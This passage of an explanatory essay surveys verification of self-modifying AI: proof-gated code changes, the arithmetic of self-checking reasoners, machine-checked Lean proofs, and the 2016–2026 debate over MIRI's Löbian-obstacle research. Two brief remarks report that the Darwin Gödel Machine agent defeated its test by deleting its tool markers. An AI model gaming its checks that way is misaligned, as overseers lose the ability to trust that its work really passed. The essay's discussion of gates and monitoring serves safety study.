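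Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Programs running on it can change the interpreter itself, including its rule for applying a function to its inputs. Normally (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) is meaningless because 2 is not a function. One proposed change treats a number in the first position as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a proof in Lean that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning that whatever already worked still gives the same result. This change has such a proof, so it passes. A second proposed change doubles every numerical result. It would make (+ 1 2) give 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

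The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if the new rules pass another check one level up. An independent proof checker stays in place throughout, so the system never has to prove that a replacement for its own checker is sound. Löb's theorem would make such a proof difficult.

A conservative extension provides a narrow kind of safety. The proof does not show that the new behaviour is useful or harmless. The rule would also block many repairs, since fixing a program that gives wrong answers means changing its results. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate cannot work together.

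### How well language models check their own reasoning

A system without such a gate might check its own reasoning. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that the language models of the time could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse by revising them. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning, check them and try again.

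Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when this kind of self-checking helps. In their simplified model, a reasoner proposes a step, judges whether it is right, and tries again if it judges the step wrong. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance that the reasoner rejects a right step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted step is then right with probability

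μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is at least μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. A reasoner that judged its steps by tossing a coin would have e₋ + e₊ = 1, so a checker even slightly better than chance is of some use.

Even a poor checker can make a large difference over many steps. Suppose 90% of proposed steps are right, and the reasoner rejects 20% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Then 96% of accepted steps are right. The chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake rises from about 12% without the check to about 44% with it.

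The theorem allows unlimited attempts and assumes that each one is a fresh chance to get the step right. A reasoner that makes and approves the same mistake every time gains nothing by trying again. 44% is also still far too low for a check that has to approve changes to its own code.

Yu and colleagues also trained small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Learning to check steps helped the models learn to produce them. Reinforcement learning then made the models check themselves more often and improved their results on problems like those in training, but it did little to reduce their checking errors. These models are tiny, so the result is only suggestive for commercial systems, but it does show that a model that checks itself often may not do so accurately.

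Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reviewed the evidence and concluded that models' internal checks are still fragile and that the gains from self-revision level off quickly. Much of that evidence comes from older models, so it may understate what current ones can do.

### What a reliable checker makes possible

Such models can achieve a lot in mathematics when a trusted checker examines every step. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two formulas for square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the formulas still differ only in their plus and minus signs. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant can be computed quickly, but the work needed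 for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method of adding and multiplying. The theorem shows that, for ordinary numbers, no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. If each line independently had a 99.99% chance of being right at the first attempt, the chance that all 73,000 were right would be 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. Because Lean rejects faulty lines, the model can keep replacing them until the whole proof passes.

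*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). In September, OpenAI had also used Lean for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (discussed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

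Most self-modifications have no such checker. Whether a new tool or training method makes an AI better depends on how the changed system performs on tasks that nobody listed in advance, so developers have to run experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not. In its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but their research fell short when the papers' own authors graded it. Even for code, the checker is often another fallible model. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that people at AI companies increasingly use AI systems to write the tests and check the code as well. If one model writes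 both the change and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

Some properties of a change are still easy to check. The agent that removed its tool markers would have failed a comparison of the marker code before and after the change. A gate could require proofs or exact comparisons for these properties and use tests for the rest. Moser and colleagues recommend combining such strict checks with time-limited tests, isolated test environments and gradual deployment.

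## Whether idealised models of reasoning help with real AI systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself by running tests. It contains no logical inductor, and its developers did not need a way around the Löbian obstacle. Other researchers had doubted for years that practical systems would need either. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding in 2016 whether to fund MIRI, published reviews of MIRI's papers that contain many of these doubts.

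### The 2016 reviews

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the five results it considered most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Twelve people reviewed the four that MIRI had written up: seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and the funder's technical advisers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. MIRI presented the fifth, logical induction, in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk.

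Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Its advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

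Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL did best of the three. The outside reviewer of that paper called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noticed that the software apparently had no program for checking proofs in inner HOL, which a self-updating system would need. In predictions submitted beforehand, Soares had given this paper only a 10% chance of a good external review.

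The paper on answers that arrive late got the worst reviews. One reviewer found gaps in its proofs, and MIRI later published clarifications. Another thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

### Systems that reason by heuristics

One adviser doubted that the Löbian obstacle would ever matter, because practical AI systems would reason mainly by heuristics and use logic only where it helped. Even if someone built an agent that acted on proofs, the adviser thought there were easier solutions, such as adding enough axioms for any finite number of successors.

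Soares agreed that real agents would rely on heuristics, but he argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if the ideal it approximates would not work. He added that self-reference causes trouble outside logic too, so people who design heuristics should know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Nobody at MIRI planned to run agents that used the finite tower of axioms. They were trying to design a safe AI in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, to find out what they still did not understand.

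Soares was right that the problem extends beyond logic, because Moser and colleagues' contrary program defeats any fully automatic gate that always finishes, whether the gate uses proofs or tests. His point about approximations is weaker, because spam filters that roughly follow Bayes' theorem work well even though a logically omniscient Bayesian is impossible to build. Soares could reply that the Bayesian ideal would work with unlimited computing power, whereas an agent that proves its own soundness is inconsistent no matter how much computing power it has. But that difference matters only if practical systems approximate such an agent, and people don't seem to approximate one.

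Soares expected principled probabilistic reasoning to avoid the problem, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to formalise that intuition. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors does so, but only in the limit.

### Guarantees about the limit

An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper describes what a system will eventually do. To judge safety, the adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system with limited time to think behaves reasonably.

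The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a method by which an AI learns how much each action is worth. Q-learning takes the highest estimate among the available actions as the value of a situation, which makes its estimates too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate is 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, chooses the action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the two sets are independent, the average is 0. This correction also improved deep learning systems.

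The adviser also thought that inductive coherence measured a system's strength more than its safety. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if its probabilities are well calibrated. An inductively coherent system that is wrongly certain a modification is safe may install it before doing the extra computing that would correct the mistake.

An outside reviewer raised the related problem that someone who needs a probability quickly cannot tell how close the current estimate is to the final one. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work this out in general, which is true for logical inductors.

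Soares accepted much of this. He thought work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help, while MIRI looked for the most basic gaps in the theory. The inductively coherent algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and 2^(2ⁿ) steps is about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Soares still counted the algorithm as progress, because Solomonoff induction is not computable at all.

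Soares also gave a broader reason for studying logical uncertainty, using the example of a function that scores an AI's next action by how good the universe will be as a result. The AI has to find a high-scoring action, but the function would take too long to compute, so the AI has to make good guesses about its output. He found it worrying that nobody knew how to do this properly, even in principle.

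That is a good reason to want a theory, but it does not answer the adviser's objection about fixed systems. Logical induction has the same weakness, since its prices on any particular day can be absurd.

### Whether self-improvement needs its own theory

Christiano helped invent the probabilistic logic that MIRI used against the Löbian obstacle, but he doubted that self-improvement was a distinctive safety problem. His *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes an agent A that shares people's values, estimates things as well as they do, and is considering building another agent, B. A can judge B as it judges anything else, by estimating how well the world would go with B in it, and its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to that AI.

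Christiano thinks "tens" of self-modifications is a more realistic number than billions. He is responding to the objection that self-modification needs unusually high confidence because small risks add up over billions of changes. Ten changes that each make an AI 30% more efficient multiply its efficiency by about 13.8 (1.3¹⁰), and by then it can quickly redo the earlier design work. The AI can also install small improvements in batches, and the old version can monitor the new one.

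How safe each change must be depends on how many changes there are. To keep the total risk of a serious fault below 1% over 30 changes, the risk per change must be below about 1 in 3,000, which careful testing might achieve for some kinds of fault. With a billion changes, it must be below about 1 in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anything short of proof could show that. If Christiano is right about the number of changes, even the descending tower of proof systems would last long enough.

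Another worry is that designers might leave out a valid pattern of reasoning. The first AI would then reject it and build successors that rejected it too. Christiano replies that an effective predictor will come to accept any pattern that leads to correct predictions. He thinks people learn to trust themselves in the same way, from experience. In his view, an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If he learns that he assigns 49% probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", he changes his mind and believes it.

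His argument works for the agent he describes, but that agent already has the right values and makes unbiased estimates. If an agent's values or estimates are flawed, it will use them to judge its successor, and may remove whatever would have revealed the flaw. Demski and colleagues had to make a similar assumption in their tiling theorem, which requires the agent to know what its later choice is worth.

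In an online discussion, Steinhardt said that MIRI had oversold the probabilistic logic. He found the result interesting but questioned the motivation for it. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. He suggested that an AI could choose modifications that were easy to verify. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and check every route from one group to another.

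Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had exaggerated the result's importance, but said there was still no formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Another participant, who had attended a MIRI workshop, pointed out that MIRI had *started* from the idea of requiring a proof for every modification. The Löbian obstacle arises only when the new version also acts on proofs.

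This is a fair correction, but Steinhardt's approach can still work if the system never replaces its proof checker, as in Amin's gate for self-modifying software. The drawback is that the system cannot improve the checker.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which included logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. He thought there was about a 25% chance that this research would apply to advanced AI systems. He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. Overall, he saw about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI.

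Dewey had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. His main example was AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. He also thought more AI researchers would support the research if it were very promising. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes provided better examples of useful basic theory.

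Soares also expected early design choices to matter, citing the programming language C as an example. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision was still causing security holes decades later.

Dewey preferred an approach in which people would demonstrate good reasoning or approve the AI's reasoning, so a very harmful decision would require a series of steps that people had endorsed. The AI would also consult people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey admitted that hardly anyone had studied whether this would work for systems much more capable than people. He still wanted MIRI to continue at about the same size, partly because few others would do the work if it stopped.

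Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

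### What became of the programme

By then MIRI had moved its main effort to a new project, most of which it kept private. MIRI wanted to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods for training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. His verdict was about the 2017 project, not the older work on logical uncertainty and self-trust, which continued on a smaller scale.

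MIRI's favourite public work that year included infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. If they are all wrong, an ordinary Bayesian may still become confident in one of them. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this weakness, which logical induction does not resolve.

The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI gave priority to an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time. MIRI (2024) explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than expected. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage in the longer term, and wanted it to use its experience with theory to support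 safety standards.

According to MIRI's announcement, the team working on the older theory, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In August he had still not found funding.

MIRI's public position also hardened. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. A year later, MIRI (2025) planned to spend 2026 working out how to halt the development of superintelligence and helping others raise the alarm. The 2026 work listed in its updates includes a memo on China's willingness to discuss global AI governance and a news channel, AI StopWatch.

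Researchers elsewhere continued to develop the theory. Demski published the tiling results with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025, and Christiano and his colleagues at ARC developed heuristic estimators. ALTER (2024), an organisation in Israel, reported that it was continuing work on infra-Bayesianism and separating that work from its other activities. In a 2026 survey for mathematicians, Levine presented logical induction as a tool for studying cooperation between programs.

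### What trained systems imply

The advisers' 20-year forecast about deep learning looks accurate after ten years. Companies built the most capable AI systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data, not by deriving them from a theory of logical uncertainty. These systems reason mostly by heuristics and use formal proof as a tool, much as one of the advisers expected.

MIRI did not predict that the first powerful systems would run on logic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a debate with Steinhardt and Amodei in which Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky was willing to put a neural network for vision inside a carefully designed AI, but he was much more pessimistic about adding a safe design to an existing system. Soares wrote in 2016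 that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. He hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but so far it has not.

The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to make a system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Trained systems have not settled this. Their known failures look more like the specific faults that the advisers expected than like the Löbian obstacle. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated its test by deleting its tool markers, which involved no paradox of self-reference. But Dewey's alternative has not had a clean test, because he imagined people approving the way an AI reasons, whereas developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer without anyone approving the steps that led to it.

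Proof is more practical than it was in 2016, when an adviser thought people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they built, and Soares largely agreed. Language models can now write tens of thousands of lines of machine-checked proof, so labour is much less of an obstacle. However, those proofs are about mathematics and source code. To prove that a large neural network is safe, someone would first have to state precisely what safe behaviour is and find reliable bounds on what the network does. Scrivens has proved such bounds only for networks with far fewer parameters than GPT-2.
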